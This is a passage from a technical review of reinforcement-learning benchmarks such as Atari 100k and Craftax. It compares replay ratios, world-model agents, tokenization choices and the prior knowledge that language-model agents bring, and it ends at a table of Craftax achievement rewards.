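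A benchmark that limits interactions but not computation therefore compares methods at only one end of the trade-off between the two. It gives researchers a reason to raise the replay ratio and network size as long as the score improves, however small the gain. A method that scores almost as well with a hundredth of the computation ranks lower.

*Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (Long, Blair and van Hoof, 2022) presents NAIT, an agent that trains quickly and has no neural network. It compresses each image with a fixed formula, finds similar situations in its memory and averages the returns that followed them. On Atari 100k, NAIT trained in 7.2 minutes per game, compared with 3.5 hours on the same machine for SPR, the predecessor of SR-SPR. Its median score was 0.31 of human level, and SPR's was 0.415. A ranking by score would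 put SPR first, but NAIT could be far more useful for testing many ideas quickly.

Long and colleagues argue that methods requiring a lot of computation also make research less accessible and comparisons harder. They say that SimPLe's heavy use of computation was one reason why Atari 100k, which later researchers used to test their methods, covers only 26 games, a subset in which exploration is relatively easy.

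Which end of the frontier matters depends on how much computation one interaction is equivalent to. Rybkin and colleagues add the two resources together as C + δD, where δ is the number of operations each interaction counts as. They set δ to reflect running time, using 5 billion operations for OpenAI Gym and only 10,000 for Isaac Gym, which simulates many robots at once on a graphics processor.

By their formulas, raising the half-cheetah agent's ratio from 1 to 16 takes about 1.5 billion extra operations for every interaction it saves. That is worthwhile in OpenAI Gym, where interactions are slow to simulate, but it is far too much computation in Isaac Gym, which simulates them very fast on a graphics processor. Rybkin and colleagues used replay ratios between 1/1,024 and 1/65,536 in their Isaac Gym experiments. Craftax also runs very fast on a graphics processor, so a researcher who only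 wanted a good Craftax player would usually do better to collect more data.

The best ratio also depends on the combined budget of data and computation. On DeepMind Control, Rybkin and colleagues found that it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that budget. A ratio tuned for short runs may therefore be too high for long ones.

### Robots and limits on computation

Training repeatedly on each interaction takes more computation, but simulated benchmarks stand in for physical robots, where data is hard to collect. If a million interactions take weeks and wear out the machine, even a large amount of computation may be worthwhile to learn more from each one.

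There is some evidence that methods from these benchmarks are useful on real robots. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) trained a small race car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with BRO's value-network design. But all three robots started from policies already trained in simulation. A benchmark that starts every agent from scratch doesn't test learning from scarce real data after training on simulated data that is easy to generate.

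Computation time also matters when training on a robot. If a robot acts 20 times a second, a million interactions take about 14 hours. At that rate, a replay ratio of 8 leaves about 6 milliseconds for each gradient step. If the steps take longer, the robot must wait or some of the training must happen later. Fu and colleagues point out that gradient steps have to run one after another, whereas most of the extra computation in a larger network can run in parallel. Two agents that need the same total computation can therefore differ greatly in how well they keep up with a robot.

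A benchmark can limit both interactions and compute. *tinywmcraft_200k* provides about 200,000 recorded interactions from Craftax-Classic and allows ten minutes of training on one A100. However, it tests world models rather than agents, scoring how well a model predicts the game's images and the effects of actions. A trained agent collected the data in advance, so a method can't gain by exploring better.

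A similar test for agents could allow one million interactions and one hour on a specified graphics processor. Researchers would have to decide whether to spend the hour on a higher replay ratio, a larger network or simulated experience. The result would depend partly on how well they had optimized their code, and the time limit would need revising as hardware improved. Limiting arithmetic operations instead of time would avoid both problems but ignore the difference between sequential and parallel work. Researchers can also report results for several amounts of computation without changing the benchmark, as Schwarzer and colleagues did by publishing BBF's scores at different replay ratios alongside its running time.

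## Learning from a world model's simulated experience

Replay lets an agent learn more from the interactions it has had, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A world model can be used to predict this, though not always correctly, and training on its predictions doesn't count towards the interaction budget.

The image version of Craftax-Classic, with a budget of one million interactions, allows an unusually close comparison of agents with and without a world model. Dedieu and colleagues built strong agents of both kinds, and Kim and colleagues then improved the one with a world model.

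### The agent to beat

Dedieu and colleagues began by improving an existing PPO agent that had no world model. They enlarged its network from 4 million weights to about 56 million and gave it memory through a recurrent network, which passes a summary of the past from one step to the next. Without memory, an agent loses track of objects such as lakes and tables as soon as they leave the screen.

The memory improved the return more than the network's size did. The large network without memory reached a return of 41.8 percent, while a smaller network with memory reached 51.4 percent. The full agent reached 55.49 percent after 15 minutes of training. DreamerV3, a much slower agent with a world model, had reached 53.2 percent on the original Crafter.

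They then combined their PPO approach with an ordinary transformer world model and trained the policy only on the model's simulated experience. This agent's return was 31.93 percent, so at that point adding the world model had lowered the return.

### Mixing real and imagined practice

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can also serve as a world model. Researchers turn each game frame into a sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of the image. The transformer learns to predict the next frame's tokens from recent frames and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. It also predicts whether the agent earns a reward and whether the episode ends.

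In each round, Dedieu and colleagues' agent trains its policy on new real interactions, then updates its world model 500 times on recorded 20-step sequences. The world model trains on each real interaction about 100 times, roughly as often as TD3 does.

After the first 200,000 real interactions, each round also includes 150 policy updates inside the model. For each update, the agent starts 48 imagined games from recorded frames, plays each for 20 steps and makes one PPO pass over the results. This adds 144,000 imagined steps to the 4,608 real ones in each round, for a total of about 25 million imagined steps over a full run.

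The imagined games are short because the model's errors compound, and because longer sequences wouldn't fit in the memory of the eight graphics processors the researchers used. But very short games would help little. Dedieu and colleagues cite earlier research in which one-step rollouts were no better than ordinary replay.

Many recent agents with world models train their policies entirely on imagined experience. Adding PPO updates on real data raised this agent's return from 31.93 to 43.36 percent. After all the later improvements, removing these updates still cut its return from 67.42 to 55.02 percent, about the same as that of the agent with no world model. It also made the results much less consistent, raising the standard error from 0.6 to 5.3 points. Real data probably helps because a policy trained only in the model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and regular practice in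 the real game corrects this.

The delay before imagined practice matters even more. When the agent practised in the model from the beginning, its return was only 33.54 percent, because the model had seen too little of the game to make useful predictions. Even when imagined practice starts after 200,000 interactions, performance drops for a while. Dedieu and colleagues removed this drop by increasing the number of imagined updates gradually, but the final return was slightly lower, at 65.71 percent.

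The delay can probably be much shorter than 200,000 interactions. Kim and colleagues tried 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 with their version of the agent and chose 50,000.

### Turning tiles into tokens

The first version of the world model used a common type of tokenizer called a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses the whole image into a grid of 64 features and replaces each feature with the closest entry in a list called a codebook. The network learns the codebook during training, so token 37 might mean one thing early on and something else later, and the world model has to keep relearning what the tokens mean.

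Dedieu and colleagues made two changes. They first cut each image of 63 by 63 pixels into 81 squares of 7 by 7 pixels, the size of the game's tiles, and turned each square into a token separately. They then replaced the VQ-VAE with a lookup in a codebook that can hold 4,096 squares. For a new square p, the tokenizer finds the closest square e in the codebook. If the squared distance ‖p − e‖² is at most 0.75, p gets the same token as e. Otherwise, the tokenizer adds p to the codebook, where entries never change.

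The last improvement, block teacher forcing, changes how the transformer predicts a frame. Ordinarily, it predicts the 81 tokens one after another, using

p(token i of the next frame | past frames, past actions, tokens 1 to i − 1 of the next frame)

With block teacher forcing, it predicts all 81 at once, using

p(token i of the next frame | past frames, past actions)

This cut total training time from 22 hours to under 13. It also made the predictions more accurate, which Dedieu and colleagues attribute to the transformer now processing all parts of a frame together and to errors in one token no longer spreading to the next.

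The table shows how the return and the Crafter score, which favours breadth, rose with each change.

| Version of the agent | Return (%) | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only in the world model | 31.93 | 4.98 |
| + real data for the policy | 43.36 | 8.85 |
| + tile-sized squares | 58.92 | 19.36 |
| + fixed codebook | 64.96 | 25.55 |
| + block teacher forcing | 67.42 | 27.91 |
| + eight times as many world-model updates | 69.66 | 31.77 |

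Cutting the image into tiles helped most, adding 15.6 points to the return. This change also put the agent with a world model ahead of the agent without one.

The last row comes from a slower variant in the latest version of the paper. It trains the world model 4,000 times per round instead of 500, so it uses each real interaction more than 800 times. The return rose by only 2.2 points, and the training time went from 13 hours to 46.

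Dedieu and colleagues tested whether the better agents had better models by giving three of the models the same starting frames and actions and comparing 20 predicted steps with what happened in the game. A separate network identified the contents of each predicted frame. The final model was the most accurate at every step. Some of its errors were harmless, such as a zombie appearing where one could have appeared but didn't. The first model's predictions more often broke the rules of the game, for instance by adding wood that the player hadn't collected. Even the final model once predicted that the player made a wooden sword without any wood.

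### Keeping track of objects

Kim and colleagues set out to fix a drawback of block teacher forcing. The transformer chooses the tokens of a frame independently, so they may not fit together. Suppose a cow is equally likely to stay where it is or move one tile to the right. The model gives each of the two tiles a 50 percent chance of containing the cow. If it then chooses the contents of each tile separately, a quarter of its predictions will contain two cows and another quarter will contain none.

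Their solution treats the next frame as a matching problem. Each tile either receives a copy of a token from the previous frame or a newly generated one, and each old token can be copied only once. A cow can then move, but it can't multiply. Copying the token from tile i to tile j earns

p_j(token i) − 0.6·d²

where p_j(token i) is the probability the transformer gives that token at tile j, and d is the distance between the tiles, which can be at most two. Generating a new token at tile j earns

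max p_j − 0.3

where max p_j is the probability of the most likely token there. An algorithm then looks for the combination with the highest total.

The resulting agent reached a return of 72.46 percent and a score of 35.60. But Kim and colleagues also changed the transformer's positional encoding, which marks each token's position. The older encoding treats a frame as a single row of 81 tokens, so the tile to the right is one place away and the tile below is nine. The new one records row, column and time separately, which makes it easier for the transformer to learn that a step down works the same way everywhere on the screen.

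Their own comparison shows that the encoding supplied most of the gain:

| Version | Return (%) | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of Dedieu and colleagues, rerun with new settings | 68.55 ± 0.72 | 27.24 ± 0.86 |
| + new positional encoding | 71.85 ± 0.63 | 33.94 ± 1.10 |
| + token matching | 72.46 ± 0.45 | 35.60 ± 0.92 |

The encoding accounts for 3.30 of the 3.91 points gained in return and about 80 percent of the gain in score. Token matching adds the remaining 0.61 points of return, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.77), and its gain in score is only slightly larger than its standard error. The published numbers therefore don't support Kim and colleagues' claim that the improvement from token matching is statistically significant.

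The formulas may explain why matching adds so little. Copying a token from a neighbouring tile carries a penalty of at least 0.6, while generating a new one carries a penalty of only 0.3, and the copied token can't be more probable than the most probable one. An exact solution would therefore leave a tile unchanged or generate a new token for it, but never copy from another tile. The algorithm finds only an approximate solution, so the program may behave differently. But when Kim and colleagues set the distance penalty to zero, which does make copying from other tiles worthwhile, the return was almost the same, at 72.08 percent. With a distance penalty of 0.3 it was 71.10 percent, lower than without matching.

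The share of frames that the model predicted entirely correctly also rose, from 46.9 to 51.1 percent. No model could reach 100 percent, because creatures move at random and new terrain keeps appearing. The improvement was about the same in frames with and without creatures (4.5 and 4.4 points), although matching should help mainly with things that move. This test apparently compared the complete new agent with the old one, so the positional encoding could be responsible for this improvement too.

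The new agent's lead shrank in the second half of training. After 500,000 interactions, its return was 63.1 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for the older agent with the same settings, a gap of 8.8 points. By one million, the gap was 3.9 points. Part of the benefit of a better world model at this budget is therefore faster early learning.

Kim and colleagues compare their agent with the faster variant of Dedieu and colleagues' agent, because they thought the slower one took too much compute to train. Their agent's return is 5 points higher than the faster variant's and 2.8 points higher than the slower one's.

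### The full game

On the full Craftax game, Kim and colleagues' agent clearly beat the faster variant but was level with the slower one. The slower variant scored 7.20 percent and their agent 7.09, a difference within the variation between runs. Even these two agents earn only about 16 of the 226 available points.

*Simulus* describes an agent that reached 6.59 percent. It receives a symbolic map instead of images, and its policy trains only on experience simulated by its world model. The agent also earns a small bonus for going where the world model is uncertain, which it measures by how much four separate predictions of the next observation disagree. Because it earns this bonus in simulation, it can learn to seek out unfamiliar situations before using real interactions on them.

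This could easily waste a small budget on things that are new but useless. Still, removing the bonus clearly hurt performance on Atari and simulated robots. The researchers left Craftax out of these tests to save computation, so it isn't clear how much the bonus helped there.

In *Simulus*, the policy also trains on a large amount of experience that the interaction budget doesn't count. For every 100 real interactions in Craftax, it trains on 128,000 imagined steps, which adds up to about 1.2 billion over the whole run. That is more than the entire budget of the Craftax-1B Challenge. Imagined steps are less informative than real ones, since everything in them comes from the same million interactions, but they still take time to compute.

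In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report a further improvement on Craftax-1M. They train the world model to predict which parts of an observation will change, as well as the observation itself. In a symbolic map, for example, a change is any tile whose contents differ from the previous step. When too much changes at once, as when the scene suddenly changes, they leave these predictions out of training and focus on the new observation. They applied the idea to two existing types of world model, including *Simulus*, and report gains of 10 to 45 percent across four benchmarks, which did not include Craftax-Classic.

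### Two days for a million interactions

Higher returns on Craftax-Classic have come with much longer training times:

| Agent | Return (%) | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedieu and colleagues, no world model | 55.49 | 15 minutes | one A100 |
| Dedieu and colleagues, faster variant | 67.42 | 12.7 hours | eight H100s |
| Dedieu and colleagues, slower variant | 69.66 | 45.8 hours | eight H100s |
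| Kim and colleagues | 72.46 | 48.2 hours | one RTX 3090 |

The hardware differs too much for exact comparisons, because the RTX 3090 is an older consumer card and the H100 is a newer, much faster data-centre processor. Still, the twelve-hour runs on eight H100s probably made poor use of the hardware. Kim and colleagues also ran the older agent on their single RTX 3090, which should manage far less computation in two days than eight H100s can in twelve hours. It finished in 46.3 hours, even with twice as many imagined updates per round.

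Whatever the exact ratio, runs with these agents are no longer short, and short runs are Craftax's main attraction. At the game's fastest measured speed, 48.2 hours would allow about 70 billion real interactions, but that measurement used a different graphics card and symbolic observations. Images are about ten times slower, so with them the number might be closer to 7 billion.

Training a large network on images takes longer still. A more cautious estimate uses the speed of the agent without a world model, which needs 15 minutes per million interactions on an A100. At that rate, it could complete about 193 million interactions in 48.2 hours. The papers don't report how well it would play after that many. But with symbolic observations, Matthews and colleagues' PPO agent nearly solved the game in a billion interactions, which take less than an hour when the game runs at its fastest.

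Someone who only wants a good Craftax-Classic player should therefore let the agent play more. The world model, like heavy use of replay, makes sense if the game stands in for a task where interactions are hard to collect, such as controlling a robot.

Training time matters for research even when the method is worthwhile. Kim and colleagues trained their agent with ten seeds, which takes 20 days on one card, while ten runs of the agent without a world model take two and a half hours. When training is this slow, researchers mostly lose the usual benefits of a small interaction budget, which are more seeds and more tuning.

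Neither Dedieu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compare their agents with one that has no world model but uses a similar amount of computation for replay, as BBF does on Atari. Some of the world model's advantage may come from training longer on the same data.

### How much the tiles matter

Knowing a single number, the tile size, makes a large difference. The return of Dedieu and colleagues' agent fell from 67.42 percent to 57.28 percent with squares of 5 by 5 pixels, and to 45.55 percent with squares of 9 by 9.

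They call performance at the other sizes "competitive", which is generous. With 9 by 9 squares, the agent scored 10 points lower than the one without a world model. With 5 by 5 squares, it scored 1.8 points higher, which is within the normal variation between runs.

The grid probably matters because it keeps the vocabulary small. A square that matches a tile contains one type of ground or object, perhaps with a creature on it. Every square of 9 by 9 pixels covers parts of at least four tiles. With 17 types of block, four tiles can form more than 80,000 combinations. Most are rare, but the codebook holds only 4,096 entries.

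World models that aren't given the tile size haven't clearly beaten the agent without a world model at this budget. When Dedieu and colleagues gave their final agent a VQ-VAE for the whole image, its return was 45.86 percent. DART, another agent with a transformer world model, reached 55.45 percent, almost the same as the agent without one. Better tuning might change this, and some of the published results are for Crafter instead of Craftax-Classic. On current evidence, though, the advantage of world models here depends heavily on being given information about the grid.

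Dedieu and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenizer is sensitive to the size of the squares and could need a very large codebook in games with more varied images. They argue that neither problem is severe in Craftax-Classic, and point to good results on other games. On the full Craftax game, their world model raised the return from 4.63 percent to 7.20 percent. But Craftax also consists of tiles, and they again set the squares to the right size, 10 by 10 pixels.

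They also tested the method on the four games of MinAtar. After a million interactions, the agent with a world model scored 2.41 times as much on average as the one without. Most of this gain came from *Asterix*, where the score rose sixfold. Scores on the other three games rose by between 9 and 41 percent. MinAtar's screens are also grids, of 10 by 10 cells, and the researchers leave games without grids to future work. Each token covered four cells, which shows that tokens needn't match single objects. The researchers had to change several settings for MinAtar, including using about 13 times as many imagined updates per round.

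Kim and colleagues tested token matching on Atari 100k by adding it to the agent from *Simulus*, which learns its own image tokens. The interquartile mean rose from 0.990 to 1.092, but the ordinary mean and the median fell slightly. The new agent did better on 15 of the 26 games and worse on 11. Its score rose by almost half on *Kangaroo* and fell by half on *Breakout*. With five seeds per game, these results are modest evidence that matching helps.

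The Atari result shows that token matching can work without tiles. It isn't evidence for the tile-sized squares, because the Atari agent doesn't use them. It also doesn't show that agents need a world model to do well on these games, since BBF reached 1.045 without one.

On Craftax, token matching also relies on some knowledge of the screen. Kim and colleagues apply the matching only in the central part of the map. They use the transformer's predictions directly in the inventory panel and at the edges of the map, where new terrain appears. They stress that the distance rule is the same for every benchmark, but someone still had to specify the central region for Craftax.

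A tokenizer may not need the exact tile size as long as it preserves the layout of the image. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* introduced EMERALD, an agent that learns to represent each image as a 4 by 4 grid of cells, much coarser than the game's own grid. After ten million interactions on Crafter, EMERALD scored 58.1 percent. It scored 31.8 percent when it had to compress each image into a representation without a spatial layout. DreamerV3, which also uses such a representation, often missed small but important details such as diamonds and arrows.

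EMERALD had ten times the budget, so its score isn't comparable with the others here. At its reported 27 frames per second on one RTX 3090, a run of one million interactions would take about ten hours, less than a quarter of the time Kim and colleagues needed on the same type of card. Running it on Craftax-Classic at that budget would take little compute and would show how much a world model can add without being given the tile size.

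## Knowledge an agent brings to the benchmark

A fixed interaction budget allows a fair comparison of learning only if the agents start with the same knowledge. Otherwise, an agent may score higher after a million interactions because it learned more during the run or because it had less left to learn. Dedieu and colleagues gave their world model the tile size, which is a small advantage compared with what some other agents are given.

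An agent with random weights starts with the least knowledge. At first it can't tell a tree from a lake or predict that trees provide wood. A language model that has read the rules of the game is at the other extreme.

### Inferring the order of achievements from rewards

It isn't always obvious how much knowledge an agent has been given. Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, raised the Crafter score of a well-tuned PPO agent from 15.6 to 21.8 percent after a million interactions. Dedieu and colleagues excluded this method from their comparison because, they wrote, it "uses external knowledge about the achievement hierarchy".

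That description seems to be wrong. Moon and colleagues state that their agent doesn't know how many achievements exist, how they depend on one another or which ones it has unlocked. It has to infer all of this from its rewards.

The rewards recorded in an episode show when the agent unlocked a new achievement, but not which one. After several rounds of PPO, the method uses the recorded episodes to train the network to represent each situation and action similarly to the achievement that followed. It also pairs achievements from different episodes that have similar representations, and makes those representations more similar. To check the effect, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the next achievement from the network's representation of a situation. It was 45 percent accurate with ordinary PPO and 74 percent accurate with the new method.

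The method assumes that large rewards mark distinct milestones and that the same milestones recur in every episode. This is knowledge about a type of game, and it also helped in a different game about opening locks with coloured keys. It probably shouldn't disqualify an agent if knowing the exact tile size doesn't.

The exclusion also affected the comparison. The agent's average reward of 12.6 is about 57 percent of the maximum, slightly more than the 55.5 percent that Dedieu and colleagues reached without a world model. The two groups used slightly different versions of the game, so this small difference is weak evidence of which agent without a world model is better. Dedieu and colleagues' best agent would still have been well ahead.

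### Experience collected before the count begins

Earlier practice can be a much larger advantage. Moon and colleagues cite results for MuZero + SPR, an agent that plans with a learned model. It scored 4.4 percent on Crafter when it started from random weights and 16.4 percent after pretraining. The pretraining used 150 million steps collected by an exploration method, which is 150 times Crafter's budget, so counting only the steps taken within the budget greatly understates the experience the agent used.

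Pretraining on other games is harder to judge. An agent pretrained on videos of people playing Minecraft has used no Crafter interactions, but it may already have learned what a pickaxe is for. The more the two games have in common, the more interactions this pretraining saves.

An agent that starts from random weights can still receive a great deal of knowledge before it plays. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models "from scratch" by first having them imitate recorded games played by a much larger model. With about 85,000 recorded decisions, fewer than a tenth of Crafter's budget, the agents averaged 8.6 to 8.7 of the 22 achievements before they had practised. The decisions were so useful because the larger model already knew a lot. Counting them as 85,000 interactions would be better than counting them as zero, but would still leave out the larger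 model's own training.

### A language model that reads the paper

A language model without any training on the game Crafter outscored agents that had trained on it for a million interactions. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source text of the paper that introduced the game. The model first picked out the paragraphs that could help a player, then extracted lists of objects, goals, actions and their requirements to use as a manual.

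At each step, separate software compared the screen with the game's known textures and described it in words, for example by giving the distance and direction of the nearest tree. GPT-4 then answered nine fixed questions about what was on the screen, whether the last action had worked, which tasks were most urgent and, finally, what to do next.

This agent, SPRING, scored 27.3 percent on Crafter, compared with 14.5 percent for DreamerV3 after a million interactions. The researchers' table lists zero training steps for SPRING.

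SPRING's lead over DreamerV3 is smaller than it looks, because DreamerV3's score includes its poor early episodes, while SPRING played at the same level throughout. Average reward in the published results avoids most of this problem, and by that measure SPRING was barely ahead, with 12.3 against 11.7. That difference is well within the variation between DreamerV3's runs. SPRING also didn't have to learn what the images meant.

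Without the manual, the average reward fell to 0.5, less than the 2.1 earned by random play. With only a description of the available actions, it was 8.2. Wu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 hadn't seen Crafter, because its training data ended before the game's release. But it probably knew a lot about Minecraft, and *Mars* (2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 81 percent of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's rules, so knowing many of the rules evidently wasn't enough to play well without the manual.

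The manual was also incomplete. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, uses the same extracted text and notes that it omits the amounts of wood and stone needed for a table and a furnace, respectively. SPRING also never placed a stone, an easy achievement that agents often unlock by accident, because the manual didn't present it as useful.

The choice of model and the way researchers prompt it also affect the reward. GPT-4 scored 2.4 with the full manual but only one question per step, while GPT-3.5 scored 3.3 with all nine questions. *AgentKit* (2024) found that SPRING did worse with GPT-4-turbo, a newer and cheaper version, than with the original GPT-4. A result for "GPT-4 on Crafter" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact version and prompts.

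### Current language models in BALROG

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six games, including Crafter, without training them on the games first. The prompt explains the rules and lists the possible actions. At each step, the model receives a description of the scene, along with the model's 16 most recent observations. For Crafter, existing open-source software produces the description. If the model names an invalid action, the game carries out a default action instead.

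The Crafter result is the average share of achievements the model unlocks, so it can be compared with return as a percentage of the maximum, but not with the official Crafter score. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, models play each task five to 25 times.

In 2024, language models could collect wood, make simple tools and fight, but they didn't learn to build shelters for the night. They have improved a lot since then. Sorokin and colleagues quote the leaderboard as of November 25, 2026, where GPT-6 Astra Max scored 76.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 Max scored 68.2 percent, both using text descriptions. Kim and colleagues' best agent reached 72.5 percent on Craftax-Classic after a million interactions and two days of training.

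This comparison is flawed because Kim and colleagues' agent learned from images and had no manual, and the two versions of the game differ slightly. BALROG also lets entrants change the number of past observations and use their own prompting strategies, so even two entries on its leaderboard may have had different help. Recent models were probably also trained on Crafter's paper and source code. Random maps don't remove this advantage, because the rules stay the same.

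### Language models that guide reinforcement learning

A language model can also help another agent learn. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills, such as making a stone pickaxe. It specifies what the player needs before using each skill and what will change as a result. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each skill, and a planner puts the skills in order.

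The language model's proposals are often wrong, so SCALAR corrects them by comparing them with the first successful attempts. The initial plan for collecting a diamond required 19 wood, 11 stone and three iron, but nine wood, five stone and one iron were enough. On Craftax-Classic, the agent collected a diamond in 88 percent of episodes with these corrections and 67 percent without them. The best agent without a language model did so in 47 percent, although it was learning all the achievements while SCALAR focused on what it needed for diamonds.

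On the full Craftax game, SCALAR reached the Gnomish Mines, a deeper level that none of the other agents reached, in 9 percent of episodes. Part of this success came from saving the game just before a new skill was needed and restarting from there. Without these saved states, SCALAR reached the Mines in 1.3 percent of episodes. Such restarts are possible in a simulator but usually not with a robot.

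Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, have a language model invent the goals as well. The model reads the game's source code, from which the researchers have removed all references to achievements, and writes small programs that reward the agent for new skills. The agent never receives the game's own rewards. Each program can call earlier ones. For example, if the agent is supposed to make a stone pickaxe but has no stone, the program first directs it to mine some.

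On Craftax-Classic, this agent averaged a 67 percent success rate across the 22 achievements, compared with about 40 percent for two earlier methods that also generate their own goals. These rates aren't the same as return, because the researchers tested each achievement by directing the agent towards the skill that matched it best.

Neither project provides much evidence about learning within a million interactions. SCALAR's agents trained for one billion interactions. CODE-SHARP's trained for 100 million on Craftax-Classic and two billion on the full game, where the researchers also kept the player's health above a minimum so that episodes wouldn't end too soon. The language models helped agents learn long sequences of skills, but the agents still needed 100 to 2,000 times the usual budget.

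### A score of 70 percent after zero interactions

GPT-6 Astra's result shows that an agent can now reach a return of 70 percent before using any of its budget, at least when it is given text descriptions and the rules in the prompt.

If sample efficiency means how few interactions an agent needs to reach a given return, an agent that uses a language model and needs none can be considered infinitely sample-efficient. This definition suits someone who needs a working agent and can't collect much data. They have no reason to care where its knowledge came from, and the cost of training the language model is spread over all its uses.

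But the same reasoning would also count a hand-written program as infinitely sample-efficient, along with a saved policy that had trained for a billion interactions before the test. Neither learns anything during the test. If the purpose is to compare how well algorithms learn from experience, these agents are outside what the benchmark measures, and so is a language model whose knowledge stays fixed. The model can use what it has just seen within an episode, but in BALROG's standard setup it keeps no memory from one episode to the next.

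For a benchmark of learning algorithms, the second answer is better. It doesn't mean excluding every agent with prior knowledge, since a pretrained agent can also learn during the run. If R(n) is the return after n interactions, then

R(1,000,000) = R(0) + improvement during the run

and researchers can report both parts. Ranking agents by improvement alone would be unfair in another way, however. Going from 70 to 80 percent may require learning to find iron and diamonds, while going from 5 to 15 percent may only require learning to drink and collect saplings.

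Changing the game's rules tests more directly how much an agent relies on prior knowledge. When Zabounidis and colleagues made an iron pickaxe require two iron instead of one, SCALAR's success rate at collecting diamonds fell from 88 to 5 percent. It recovered to 86 percent after the system examined successful episodes and corrected its plan. *Mars* tests language models in versions of Crafter whose rules contradict common sense. Giving an agent the normal rules there made it do worse in one kind of altered world. Knowledge of the original game can be a disadvantage in such tests, and a high score depends more on learning.

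Human players also bring prior knowledge to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues list zero training steps for SPRING but "N/A" for human experts, who average about 65 percent of the maximum return. A person who has never played Crafter still recognizes trees, water and zombies, and can guess that a pickaxe is for mining, because the game's pictures and rules were designed to make sense to people.

At five actions a second for 16 hours a day, a person has taken about two billion actions by age 20, twice the budget of Craftax-1B. Almost none were in a survival game, so the numbers aren't equivalent. Still, it would be inconsistent to rule out a language model because of what it already knows and then treat a new human player as a beginner. Human results are useful for judging how well an agent plays, but they don't show how quickly a person with no earlier experience would learn from a million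 interactions.

### What a fair comparison would declare

A fair comparison would have to state what each agent had before its first counted interaction. For the main agents above, the declaration might begin like this:

| Agent | Starting point | Help specific to the game | Interactions used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | random weights | assumption that rewards mark achievements | 1 million |
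| Sorokin and colleagues, image version | random weights | about 4.4 million recorded expert decisions | 50 million to 1 billion |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Crafter paper, screen described in text | 0 |
| BALROG entries | trained language model | rules, screen usually described in text | 0 |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | untrained policy, language model as planner | manual, symbolic observations, saved states | 1 billion |
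| Bornemann and colleagues | untrained policy, language model that writes rewards | source code | 100 million or 2 billion |

For a pretrained model, researchers should also give the exact version and the date its training data ended, and say whether that data is likely to include the game. For demonstrations, they should say who or what produced them. They should also declare any interactions used in trial runs. CODE-SHARP, for example, trains copies of its agent to test whether a proposed skill can be learned.

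Comparisons between two agents are most informative when both start with the same knowledge and differ only in how they learn. Where that isn't possible, researchers can at least test each agent before training and again after a million interactions. Sorokin and colleagues report that imitation alone produced 9.0 achievements per episode for the image version of their agent, and that 50 million interactions raised this to 18.5. The final score alone would not show how much the agent knew before it began practising.

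## Which abilities can show within one million interactions

Even when agents start with the same knowledge, a benchmark can compare them only on skills they have time to learn. Matthews and colleagues built Craftax to require deep exploration, long-term planning and memory. An untrained agent has to learn the rules as it plays, and a budget of one million interactions gives it the equivalent of about 56 hours of human play. One of the designers finished the game in about five hours, but that player already knew the rules and could pause before every action.

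### Craftax at both budgets

Matthews and colleagues tested five methods at one million and one billion interactions, with ten seeds each. All five build on PPO. One adds memory through a recurrent network, and three add a bonus for exploring to the game's own rewards:

- RND trains a network to copy the outputs of another network, whose random weights never change. The copy is poor for unfamiliar observations, so the agent earns a bonus proportional to the error.
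- ICM trains a small world model and pays a larger bonus where its predictions are worse.
- E3B pays a bonus for situations that differ from those earlier in the same episode.

The returns below, as percentages of the maximum, come from the scoreboard that Matthews and colleagues maintain.

| Method | 1 million interactions | 1 billion interactions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| PPO with memory | 2.3 | 15.3 |
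| RND | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| ICM | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| E3B | 2.2 | 11.0 |

After one million interactions, each method earns about five of the 226 available points, mostly for achievements that already existed in Crafter. The agents rarely enter the dungeon, the first floor below the surface.

In Craftax, memory raises the return from 11.9 to 15.3 percent at one billion interactions. The agent with memory enters the dungeon much more often, and achievements there are worth more. Someone who saw only the results at one million interactions might conclude that memory hardly matters.

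The exploration bonuses don't help at either budget, but the billion-step result is much better evidence against them because those agents had time to benefit. E3B lowered the return. Matthews and colleagues suspect that Craftax gives rewards often enough to guide an agent without a bonus, and that adding one may only distract it.

Exploration can still matter. Even the plain PPO agent had an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes an agent with neither kind of bonus. After a billion interactions, it was competitive with PPO and RND agents that used bonuses and did better than PPO without any.

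E3B was also the best of the five methods at growing and eating a plant, which the agent with memory ignored. E3B's bonus led its agent to explore different parts of the game but lowered the total return.

### The floor effect

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that nearly everyone gets a similar low score, whatever their ability. We can estimate where the floor lies in Craftax from the game's rewards. The paper that introduced the game mentions 65 achievements but lists 67, and all 67 are needed to reach the maximum of 226 points.

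| Category | Achievements | Points each | Share of maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 23.9% |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 33.2% |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 31.9% |

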